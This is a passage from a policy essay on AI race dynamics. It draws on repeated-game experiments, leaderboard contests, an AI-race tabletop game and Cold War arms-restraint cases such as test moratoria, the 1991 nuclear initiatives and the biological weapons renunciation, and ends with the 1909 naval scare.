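| 33% | None | 78% | 42% |

In the first row, the temptation is so high that, in theory, no cooperation can last, and players cooperated least there. Further reductions in temptation made less difference. The bottom three rows show the effect of accidents. Most players stopped cooperating after a first defection when moves could not go wrong, but most gave their partner another chance when accidents were possible. Many explained afterward that they had assumed an error. This leniency offset an error rate of one in 16 but not one in eight. FORRT's atlas of replications records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

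Lenient strategies can be exploited. Some players reported that they cooperated at first and then defected, hoping their partner would blame the computer. When Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated which strategies players used, this one was too rare to detect, but 14 to 29 percent of players in the sessions with the highest error rate always defected. One of the most popular lenient rules was to punish only after two defections in a row. In the experimenters' simulations, a player who defected every other round could exploit this rule, because such a player rarely defects twice in a row unless the computer intervenes. Lenient players still did well in the sessions where cooperation could last, because they met enough partners who cooperated in return. In the sessions where the temptation to defect was highest, they would have done better by defecting.

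Accidents do much less harm if the parties can tell them apart from cheating. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, ran a similar game in which players could see what their partner had intended as well as what had happened. Cooperation returned to about the level of games without errors, and most players responded only to the intention. This suggests rivals could gain a lot from a procedure for investigating apparent violations before they respond. But the computer in the experiment revealed intentions truthfully, while a government that has broken an agreement will call it an accident whether or not it was one.

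Osgood's plan, GRIT, uses announcements to make intentions visible in advance. In laboratory games during the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and colleagues tested parts of the plan separately. They found that announcing a cooperative intention increased cooperation and that repeated conciliatory moves built trust. The conciliatory side was also safer from exploitation when it was as powerful as its rival, which fits Osgood's advice to keep enough weapons to retaliate. GRIT also requires a side to continue its conciliatory moves for a while even if its rival does not respond, which is a form of leniency. The later experiments with accidental moves suggest that leniency is worthwhile when restraint brings both sides a large gain, but leads to heavy losses when the temptation to cheat is high.

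### Shared and separate evidence

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that rivals who each see different evidence cooperate better than theory predicts, since in theory they should find it very hard. They divided 206 students at New York University into three groups that played the same prisoner's dilemma, with a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. In one group, players saw each other's moves exactly. In the other two, each move produced a signal that was wrong 10 percent of the time. Both players saw both signals in one of these groups, and in the other each player saw only the signal about the other's move.

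The 2015 working paper by Aoyagi and colleagues gives these cooperation rates for the last four games:

| What players saw | First round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact moves | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy signals, shared | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy signals, separate | 61% | 46% |

Players with separate signals cooperated as often as players who saw everything. In the first round, they cooperated less than players with shared signals, but the 12-percentage-point difference over all rounds was not statistically significant.

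Players who saw shared noisy signals cooperated significantly more over all rounds than those who saw exact moves. Leniency may explain this, since all of the most common cooperative strategies under noisy monitoring left a first defection unpunished, and none of those under exact monitoring did. However, Aoyagi and Fréchette had found less cooperation with every increase in noise, so it would be rash to conclude that some vagueness is good for an agreement. Aoyagi and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the kind of monitoring.

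These findings weaken but don't refute the argument for a joint inspector who reports to both sides at once. The temptation to cheat in this game was only 36 percent, lower than in Gan's table. *Private Monitoring Revisited* compared several sets of payoffs and found that shared signals increased cooperation only when players gave up a lot to cooperate and gained relatively little from it. A joint inspector may therefore matter most when restraint is barely worth it to both sides, and add little when they gain a great deal from it.

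Cooperation is also easier for two players to sustain than for an industry. Aoyagi and colleagues reprint results by Duffy and Ochs (2009), who had people play in groups of six or 14 and meet a different partner each round. Players saw what their current partner did, but not what happened between the others. Fixed pairs sustained cooperation, but it collapsed in these groups, even when they were small enough that theory allowed cooperation. Real cartels have worked hard to avoid this problem. According to studies that Aoyagi and colleagues summarize, members of the citric acid, lysine and vitamin cartels shared their sales figures with one another, and trade associations and joint sales agencies collected and circulated such information for other cartels. More than two companies are developing frontier AI, so in this respect they are closer to a cartel than to a pair of players.

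### Contests in which players can see the score

In the games above, both players are always equal, so a player who sees a rival's move learns nothing about who is stronger. In contests, one player can be ahead, and a rival's move can show this. The patent-race experiments mentioned earlier did not compare people who could see the standings with people who could not.

Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, made that comparison with 96 students at Purdue University. Two players competed over ten periods for a $10 prize, which went to whoever had the best innovation at the end. In each period a player could pay $1 to try for an innovation, and the computer drew its quality at random. The average quality was 8, and a single try beat 15 about 15 percent of the time. In half of the contests the players saw only their own results, and in the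 other half they also saw the highest quality so far and whether it was theirs.

The leaderboard reduced effort. When the two players could see it, they made 7.5 tries per contest between them, compared with 8.5 when they could not, and the winning innovation was slightly worse. In a second experiment, with 172 students in groups of four and a $30 prize, the leaderboard reduced the number of tries from 18.8 to 14.9.

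Most of this came from leaders. The next table shows how often players in the two-person contests paid for another try when they could see the leaderboard.

| Period | Best score so far | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 or less | 61% | 70% |
| 2 | Above 15 | 15% | 56% |
| 6 | 15 or less | 21% | 48% |
| 6 | Above 15 | 4% | 37% |
| 10 | 15 or less | 20% | 63% |
| 10 | Above 15 | 6% | 39% |

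A leader's score is the best score by definition, so one can compare leaders directly across the two kinds of contest. In period 6, leaders with a score of 15 or less tried again 42 percent of the time if they did not know they were ahead, and 21 percent of the time if they did. For leaders with higher scores, the rates were 13 and 4 percent. Followers tried more often than leaders in every row. They became less willing to try as the leader's score rose, though in the last period many still paid for a try when the score was hard to beat.

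This is the opposite of Harris and Vickers's prediction that the leader in a race works harder than the follower. The difference is partly due to the contest's rules. A good result lasts, so a leader who tries again may just improve an entry that would have won anyway. An AI company's best model loses value as rivals improve theirs, so a leader in AI has less reason to relax.

Some followers also persisted because of the sunk-cost fallacy. The students made a series of choices that showed whether they would keep paying for a losing project because they had already spent money on it. In the four-person contests, those who would were more likely to keep trying when behind. Neither the safety models nor the patent models include this motive. A government that has spent hundreds of billions on AI might, for the same reason, stay in a race it can see it is losing.

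Hudja and colleagues review other experiments that found different effects of feedback. Fershtman and Gneezy found that feedback could make the player who was behind drop out. Ludwig and Lünser found that it changed when people worked hard but not how much they worked in total. Deck and Kimbrough studied a contest in which nobody knew whether the innovation was possible. Hiding information led to better results in that contest, because news that rivals had not succeeded made players doubt that anyone could. By the same reasoning, a visible breakthrough could encourage competitors who had doubted that the approach would work.

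### Public rankings on Kaggle

Evidence from larger and longer contests suggests the opposite. On Kaggle, an online platform, teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Each submission's score appears on a public leaderboard. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 Kaggle contests, with an average prize of about $30,000 and almost 900 teams in each.

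All of these contests had a leaderboard, so the 2020 version of Lemus and Marshall's paper uses a model to estimate what would have happened without one. They used each contest's record to infer how able the teams were and how much each submission cost them, then simulated the same contest with the scores hidden. On average, hiding the leaderboard reduced the number of submissions by 21 percent and the best score by 1.7 percent. The stronger group of teams made about 24 percent fewer submissions. The weaker group seemed to make more, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. In about a fifth of the contests, the best score was higher with the leaderboard hidden.

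To check the average result, they set up 44 contests for students at the University of Illinois and randomly chose half to have no leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard had more submissions and better top scores, so the main conclusion does not depend on the model.

In the Kaggle records, total submissions fell by about 2 percent soon after a submission sharply raised the top score. But teams that finished in the top ten submitted about 5 percent more, while the rest submitted about 4 percent less. A sudden advance by the leader thus discouraged most competitors but motivated the strongest. The 5 percent figure may overstate the effect on strong teams, because teams that worked harder after the advance were more likely to finish in the top ten.

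Quitting followed a similar pattern. Across all teams, the chance that a submission was a team's last was 2.8 percentage points higher for each standard deviation further its score was from the top. Among teams that finished in the top quarter, this distance made almost no difference. Strong teams that are behind do not seem to give up easily, at least when they can improve with every attempt.

Differences in the length of the contests and in how often the lead changed hands help explain why leaderboards reduced effort at Purdue but increased it on Kaggle. In the model by Hudja and colleagues, a leaderboard lowers effort in a contest of ten periods, when followers have little time to catch up, but raises it in a much longer one. Lemus and Marshall found that leaderboards increased effort most when the scores of strong teams varied widely, as they might when there are many ways to attack a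 problem, and when submissions were expensive compared with the prize. This agrees with the patent-race models, in which followers keep competing if they have a chance to leapfrog the leader. The American AI companies are a few months apart, their attempts are expensive, and nobody has announced a finishing date. On this evidence, publishing who is ahead would be more likely to speed them up than to slow them down.

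Contestants on Kaggle also had little control over what the leaderboard revealed. Lemus and Marshall looked for signs that teams saved their best solutions for the end to avoid provoking others, and found none. This is probably because a team could learn how good a solution was only by submitting it. An AI company can test a model privately for months and choose when, or whether, its rivals see the result.

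### Simulated races to advanced AI

Role-playing exercises are closer to a real AI race but less controlled. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game first developed in 2018, teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would radically transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three senior facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

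Players rarely relied on what their rivals chose to show them. Cyber espionage was widespread, and theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across all the games. Companies usually raced one another. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in private, so their public statements were poor evidence of their conduct. When players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, usually because a government had stepped in, they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common.

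Many races ended with several teams reaching transformative AI at about the same time. Others split the players into national blocs, and the losing bloc used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. A losing side can only do this if it knows it is losing, so these games illustrate how revealing the gap between sides could lead to something worse than a faster race. The facilitators came away more worried about war over AI. They also came to think that good outcomes often require an agreement that the winner will respect other states' independence, whatever their form of government. This is close to the promise that Patell and Guest examine.

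These are recollections by people who ran the game, gathered by an independent interviewer. They show which patterns recurred, but not what caused them. The game's designers also wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and players who know that may expect the story to turn out badly and act accordingly. Players can't lose a real company or a real war, so they have less reason to avoid theft and military action than real decision-makers would.

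The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* trades this realism for control. It found that players who were behind became less careful, whereas the contests at Purdue and on Kaggle measured only how hard people tried. Submitting more solutions to Kaggle endangers nobody, but in AI it matters a great deal whether a follower responds to being behind by working longer hours or by skipping tests, and counting submissions would not distinguish the two.

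### From students to states

The sums in these experiments were small. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's game, a player who cheated a cooperative partner gained three points, worth about five cents, and a round of mutual cheating cost each player about 15 cents compared with cooperation. People with so little to lose can easily give a stranger the benefit of the doubt. Jervis's point about fatal betrayals applies here because a state that could lose its independence after one mistake has much less room for leniency than a student who will meet a new partner in a few minutes.

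Practice may matter more than money. In their first games, the students in that experiment earned almost the same amount however well they could see each other's behavior. The differences emerged by the third game and persisted. The cooperation rates from Harvard and New York also come from the last four games of each session, after people had learned what tended to happen. In those experiments, better visibility helped players who had already watched several agreements succeed or fail. Two governments negotiating the first pause in AI development would have no such experience, though companies that release models every few months could acquire some.

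Players in these experiments also knew the payoffs, the chance that a signal was wrong and the chance that the game would continue, all of which real rivals would dispute. Each decided alone, with no board, legislature or general staff to persuade. Monitoring cost nothing, and nobody could use it to steal a technique or find a weakness, so the transparency-security trade-off did not arise.

Most importantly, none of these experiments revealed both kinds of information. Players in the prisoner's dilemmas learned about each other's conduct, but they had no capabilities to reveal. The contests showed players their relative positions without giving them an agreement to keep. An AI company that opens itself to inspection may reveal both its conduct and its position. Researchers could compare the effects by giving players unequal starting positions and a chance to hold back, then showing some pairs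 only each other's moves, others only the score, and others both.

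## History: unilateral restraint that rivals could see

Governments have also shown restraint that a rival could see, with far more at stake than the students had. The best-documented cases involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and the responses ranged from matching cuts within eight days to expanding a secret weapons program. Nuclear testing comes closest to a controlled experiment, because one or both superpowers stopped some or all of their tests four times between 1958 and 1991, with different results.

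### The test moratorium of 1958–61

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same while the three negotiated a treaty. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) reports that the moratorium began seven months later, after many hurried tests. In the meantime, scientists from both sides discussed how to monitor a ban, and the Soviet scientists agreed to a monitoring system, according to the former American diplomat James Goodby. But the governments had signed no treaty, so the moratorium rested only on their separate announcements.

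The pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. In July 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists to prepare for a new series of tests. The series began on September 1, during a crisis over Berlin, and included dozens of tests in the atmosphere, among them the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. The United States tested underground two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April.

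Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion quickly. But they had not seen the preparations, which gave the Soviet Union a head start of more than seven months in atmospheric testing. Rivals may have prompt and reliable evidence of restraint and still get no warning that it is about to end. An AI developer could likewise honor a pause in training while collecting chips and data for a sprint.

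It is less clear that the Soviet Union meant to exploit the moratorium from the start. It kept the moratorium for nearly three years, and when it resumed testing in 1961, it blamed Western military preparations and French nuclear tests. France, an American ally that had never joined the moratorium, had exploded its first bomb in February 1960. But the surprise still affected the American response to another Soviet moratorium a quarter of a century later.

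### Kennedy's offer of June 1963

In a speech on June 10, 1963, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States gave up little by making this pledge, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, could continue to test underground, and could resume atmospheric tests as soon as another state did. Other states could easily check that it was keeping the pledge, because atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout around the world.

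About ten days after the speech, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline between their governments. On July 25, American, British and Soviet negotiators initialed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech records that Khrushchev praised it to the American envoy, Averell Harriman, on July 26. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he called it the greatest speech by an American president since Roosevelt. In the following months, according to the website Russia Matters, each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. They did not negotiate these steps in detail.

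The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence "the Kennedy Experiment" and read it as a test of the idea behind Osgood's GRIT, that small conciliatory steps can start a cycle of larger ones. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center largely agrees and describes the result as a race to reduce tension. It adds that Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson, so the cycle may have lasted longer than he thought.

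Other explanations fit the same events. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that public fear of fallout would probably not have produced the treaty without two unusual circumstances: the Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war only months before, and Khrushchev desperately needed relief from arms race spending to save his reforms and his position. The order of events also makes it hard to credit the pledge. Kennedy announced in the same speech that high-level test-ban talks would soon begin in Moscow, so Khrushchev had agreed to negotiate before he heard the offer. The Soviet Union had also just finished a large test series, in December 1962. The pledge probably helped along an agreement that both leaders already wanted.

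The two countries then banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. Kennedy had wanted to end all testing, but outsiders could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore left out underground tests, which both countries continued for more than 25 years. It ended most of the fallout and improved relations, but it did not stop either side from developing new warheads.

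Etzioni's account suggests that the exchange of concessions stalled that autumn because of its own success. The American government worried that public hopes for more agreements were too high, West Germany objected more and more bitterly, and an election year was approaching. In the models discussed earlier, each side is a single player that continues to cooperate as long as it benefits from doing so, but a real government can lose interest in restraint even while its rival is still reciprocating.

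### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985–87

In July 1985, four months after taking power, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from August 6 until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States also stopped. He renewed the moratorium several times, and it lasted about 18 months. During that time the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing only after an American test in February 1987.

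This was a larger sacrifice than Kennedy's, since it included underground tests. Seismometers could detect all but the smallest explosions, and from July 1986 a private group of American scientists ran its own instruments near the main Soviet test site. So neither a small sacrifice nor poor visibility explains the American refusal well.

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, emphasizes that the United States and the Soviet Union were at different stages of building weapons. The United States was in the middle of a modernization program that included a new bomber and a new long-range missile. Soviet modernization had slowed, with only one new strategic missile program started in the decade. Some American officials also believed that the Soviet Union had carried out an unusually large number of tests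 just before it stopped. President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up.

American officials also suspected that the moratorium was meant to block the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a defense against missiles. Their suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet document from 1986 describes how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy and space-based weapons. Many in the administration also remembered 1961. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote that they were determined "never to be taken in again" by a moratorium without provisions for verification.

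The timing of the announcement added to the suspicion. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan only a day before he told the public, which Matlock called typical Soviet procedure when no agreement was expected. The White House rushed out a counteroffer, inviting Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and the Soviet news agency dismissed it as a distraction. Each government took the other's offer for propaganda, partly because both wanted public credit.

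The moratorium may still have had an effect. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In 1988 they measured explosions together at each other's test sites, and in 1990 the two governments ratified two 1970s treaties limiting the size of underground explosions. The political scientist Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argues that Soviet persistence despite American refusal began to wear down Western distrust. This would fit GRIT, which calls for continuing for a time even if the other side doesn't reciprocate. But Gorbachev was also replacing senior officials, proposing deep cuts in nuclear weapons and meeting Reagan in person, so historians can't isolate the moratorium's effect.

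### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He also canceled several missile programs. These steps did not depend on what the Soviet Union did, but Bush asked it to take similar ones. Gorbachev replied eight days later with a list that matched most of Bush's and went further on some points. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, announced another round in January 1992.

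Some of the American measures were visible at once. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes how bomber crews at all 11 bases taxied their aircraft away from the alert areas the day after the speech, leaving no American bombers on alert for the first time in more than 30 years. Neither side could check the destruction of warheads in this way. *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* (Corin) classes the commitments as politically binding and non-verifiable. Very large reductions still followed. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to a later brief by Koch (2018).

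Bush gave up a large number of weapons, but many had lost much of their value. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, the Gulf War had shown what precise conventional weapons could do, and the Navy already wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships. Bush also wanted to save money. His defense secretary, Dick Cheney, was less enthusiastic because he thought nuclear weapons based abroad reassured allies.

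The Soviet Union had strong reasons of its own to accept the American offer. A failed coup in August had raised doubts about who controlled its nuclear weapons. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow worried most about tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, where it was losing control. The economic crisis was also deepening, and an official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Even so, many senior Soviet officials doubted that the offer was genuine and had to be persuaded, although relations were the best in decades. Bush had sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television, which may have helped.

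Gorbachev's reply included another one-year moratorium on nuclear tests, and this time the United States reciprocated. The physicist Frank von Hippel credits the Soviet moratorium with prompting a bill in Congress to halt American testing, which Bush signed in October 1992. The United States has not tested since. The Soviet Union had made almost the same offer in 1985, and monitoring had improved only somewhat since then. The larger changes were that both sides had finished most of their modernization, the Cold War was ending and the two governments had learned to work together. The different outcomes are the best evidence in these cases that the rival's situation can matter more than the act of restraint. They don't show which change was decisive, because the changes happened together.

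### Biological weapons: exploitation or disbelief

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defensive work, such as immunization. His science advisers had told him that germs acted slowly, spoiled in storage and had unpredictable effects, and the National Security Council judged their value for retaliation to be "not great". The United States also kept its nuclear and chemical weapons. But Bidgood and Revill note that extensive tests on land and at sea had convinced the Army that a large biological attack was feasible.

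The United States tried to make its restraint visible. In 1971 it began to destroy stocks and convert facilities, and the press reported this widely. The government also published more about its research and invited the Soviet health minister, who accepted, to visit a converted site. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet program, conclude that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers could follow all of this.

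The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate one for biological weapons, and that August it and the United States submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union soon expanded its secret program, much of it inside a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Russia admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

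The Soviet Union exploited American restraint only if its leaders believed that the United States had stopped and saw an opportunity in being the only side with such weapons. If they thought the Americans were continuing in secret, they were trying to keep up with a rival program that did not exist.

The available testimony suggests that the Soviets did not believe the United States had given up biological weapons. Sergei Rogov, who directed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Some Russian scholars still maintain that American research on biological weapons continued after 1969. The United States did continue defensive research, which can be hard to distinguish from work on weapons. In an essay published with Bidgood and Revill's study,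 Christopher Park argues that for this reason openness can't show that a country has no biological weapons program at all. It may give confidence only on narrower points, such as whether the country's troops train to use such weapons.

This testimony is fairly weak evidence, because Rogov was speaking long afterward about a program he had not run, and officials of a country that broke a treaty would rather say it was afraid than that it saw an advantage. There is also a third possible explanation besides disbelief and exploitation, which is that the program might have grown whatever Nixon did. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and by the early 1970s its scientists could argue that new methods in genetics made such weapons more promising. There is little evidence of exploitation, which would require that Soviet leaders expanded the program because the United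 States had stopped its own.

The distinction matters because, as in the two payoff tables, better evidence of restraint can win over a doubter but encourages an exploitative rival. In this case, both reactions may have occurred within one government, whose diplomats treated Nixon's decision as a basis for negotiation while its military apparently dismissed it.

### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

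In April 2022, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test the previous November, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris by US Space Command's count. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* explains that the United States and its allies had moved from classifying objects in space as weapons to identifying responsible behavior. Classifying weapons is hard because satellites can have several uses. A missile test that shatters a satellite is easy to define and, because of the debris, almost impossible to hide.

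The United States also gave up little by making the promise. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the country had announced no plan since the Cold War to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile, and that the wording still allowed non-destructive tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* adds that an interceptor built for missile defense can also hit a satellite, which is an easier target because its path is predictable. The United States could therefore keep the capability without destructive anti-satellite tests.

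Canada joined in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). The Secure World Foundation (2024) counted 37 participating countries by October 2023, including every member of the European Union. Of the four countries that had ever carried out such a test, only the United States made the promise. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China against and India abstaining.

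Russia and China want a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, and they object to American plans for missile interceptors there. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* observes that each side proposes binding rules only where it would give up little. Tong Zhao, in another essay published with Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks Moscow and Beijing now resist some sensible measures more strongly when Washington proposes them than they would if a third party did.

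The Federation of American Scientists lists no destructive test since Russia's in 2021. This is weak evidence that the American pledge worked, since the world also went eleven years without such a test between 2008 and 2019. Competition has continued in areas the pledge doesn't cover. In September 2026 the United States disclosed that it had weapons in orbit. *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that China fired a weapon from a satellite in October. The test reportedly left no dangerous debris, so it would not have broken the pledge even if China had joined.

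### Reciprocity in ordinary times

Famous initiatives are a small and unusual part of how rivals treat each other. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) looked for reciprocity in the everyday relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. Research of this kind scores recorded public events, from trade deals to military threats, by how cooperative or hostile they were. It then tests whether one country's behavior helps predict another's soon afterward, taking into account the second country's own habits.

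Goldstein and Freeman found that the three countries responded to one another in kind, and they summed up the improvement in relations as "two steps forward, one step back". They judged that Gorbachev's moratorium had improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, American allies and a few officials in the Reagan administration.

A later analysis, from 1991, took better account of China, however, and described the behavior of all three powers as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. Governments repeat much of what they did the month before, so a rival's concession may change little at first. Goldstein and Ward and Rajmaira also found that the United States became much less likely to reciprocate conciliatory Soviet actions in the 1980s, which matches its response to the test moratorium. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995)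 built these limits on reciprocity into a formal model of American relations with China.

This research avoids the bias toward famous cases, but it measures something broader than restraint. A friendly speech and a halt to weapons tests both count as cooperation, though a speech is much easier for a government to reciprocate. Secret programs don't appear in the public record, so the Soviet Union would have looked cooperative on biological weapons in 1972.

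### What the comparison supports

| Restraint | What it cost | What rivals could check | What rivals did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test moratorium, 1958–61 | Almost three years of tests | Atmospheric tests, but not preparations | Soviet Union resumed without warning | Berlin crisis, French tests |
| US halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Little | Atmospheric tests | Initialed a treaty after 45 days | Missile crisis, talks already arranged |
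| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Little | Closed facilities, but not secret work | Signed a treaty in 1972 and expanded a secret program | Détente, the program's own momentum |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | About 18 months of tests | All but the smallest explosions | US continued testing, and later joined talks | US modernization, memory of 1961 |
| US nuclear initiatives, 1991 | Many weapons, some already unwanted | Bombers, but not warheads | Soviet Union announced similar cuts after 8 days | Economic crisis, fear of losing control of weapons |
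| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Little | Destructive tests | 36 countries joined, but not Russia, China or India | Dispute over weapons in orbit |

The rival's own interest in stopping fits the responses best. In 1963 both superpowers had just finished a series of tests, and in 1991 both had completed most of their modernization and feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons. In 1985 only the Soviet Union was ready to stop. This reasoning would be circular if a refusal were the only evidence that the rival had no interest, but in these cases there is separate evidence, such as test schedules, weapons programs and budget estimates. A company that pauses training just after finishing a model invites Reagan's 1985 objection, especially from a competitor in the middle of its own training run.

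The ability to verify restraint affected what rivals could agree on more than whether they responded to each other's restraint. The Soviet Union answered Bush's cuts within days, although neither side could verify most of the other's. The United States ignored a testing moratorium that its seismometers could largely confirm. But Kennedy and Khrushchev could ban only the tests they could monitor without inspectors, and the unverified ban on biological weapons did not prevent a huge violation.

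There is weaker evidence that rivals are more likely to reciprocate restraint when it involves a larger sacrifice. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want reciprocation to choose measures that involve a large sacrifice and are hard to reverse, which agrees with the theory of costly signals. The 1991 initiatives fit this advice. But Kennedy's pledge, which sacrificed little and was easy to reverse, preceded a treaty, while Gorbachev's moratorium sacrificed more and did not bring an American halt. The size of the sacrifice may matter mainly when the rival would like to stop but doubts the other side's sincerity, as some Soviet officials did in 1991.

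Six cases can't settle this, particularly since historians tend to remember restraint that led to a treaty or ended in betrayal. Governments also choose when to hold back, often when they have little to lose or expect a good response. Bidgood and Revill, who studied three of these cases, warn against generalizing from them. Assessments can also change over time. The 1985 moratorium looked like a failure in 1987 and like a useful first step by 1990, while Nixon's decision looked better in 1972 than it did twenty years later.

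Some less famous cases don't clearly belong to either group. India and Pakistan have refrained from nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises and without a treaty, while building up their arsenals. In 2019 Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until the United States did. By its own account, it kept the promise until August 2025, but the United States had shown no interest in discussing it before early 2022. Dmitry Stefanovich, who defends the Russian moratorium in his essay for the same UN institute, concedes that critics could attribute the absence of missiles to a lack of industrial capacity rather than restraint.

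In all six main cases, the side that held back kept a nuclear arsenal that could deter an attack. The Soviet biological program was dangerous, but it could not have disarmed the United States. Because the victim could survive even the worst betrayal in these cases, the cases offer little guidance on how governments would behave if they thought a rival's secret advance in AI could be decisive.

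## History: what rivals did when a military gap was revealed

Two governments feared that a rival's secret advance could be decisive. In 1909 Britain thought it might lose control of the sea to Germany, and in the late 1950s the United States thought Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy its bombers on the ground. In both cases the alarm came from news of the rival's strength rather than its restraint, and the rival turned out to be weaker than it seemed.

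### The naval scare of 1909

Britain aimed to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much better than earlier battleships that navies soon counted only ships of the new type. As Sondhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, this wiped out Britain's lead and gave Germany a chance to compete almost from the start.

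Much of what Britain needed to know about the German fleet was public, because German law set the timetable for building it. The 1908 law provided for four large ships a year for four years and two a year after that. The British used such figures to forecast that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, against 18 of their own.

In the fall of 1908 the British learned that Germany was ordering battleships ahead of its timetable. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces where the information came from. A Berlin newspaper reported in October that shipyards already had orders for two battleships that the navy was not due to order until the following April, and the British naval attaché confirmed it. Trevor Dawson, an executive of the arms maker Vickers who also gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, tried to visit a shipyard in Danzig. It turned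 him away, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work on a battleship had begun. Dawson also reported that Krupp, which made Germany's naval guns, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for six months' work, roughly what all the main British arms firms together used in a year.

The Admiralty assumed that ships begun early would also be finished early, so it concluded that Germany could have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, and possibly 21. The public demanded eight new ships at once, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government asked for four and the power to order four more, and it used that power that summer.

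The reports were largely true, but the conclusion drawn from them was wrong. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval program, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, but said he had done so to get a better price and did not expect the ships any sooner. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, and in the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts. British intelligence knew a great deal about Germany's excellent shipyards and gun factories but much less about the navy's cumbersome purchasing rules or the armor monopoly that regularly delivered late, so it mistook the capacity of one part of the industry for the capacity of the whole.

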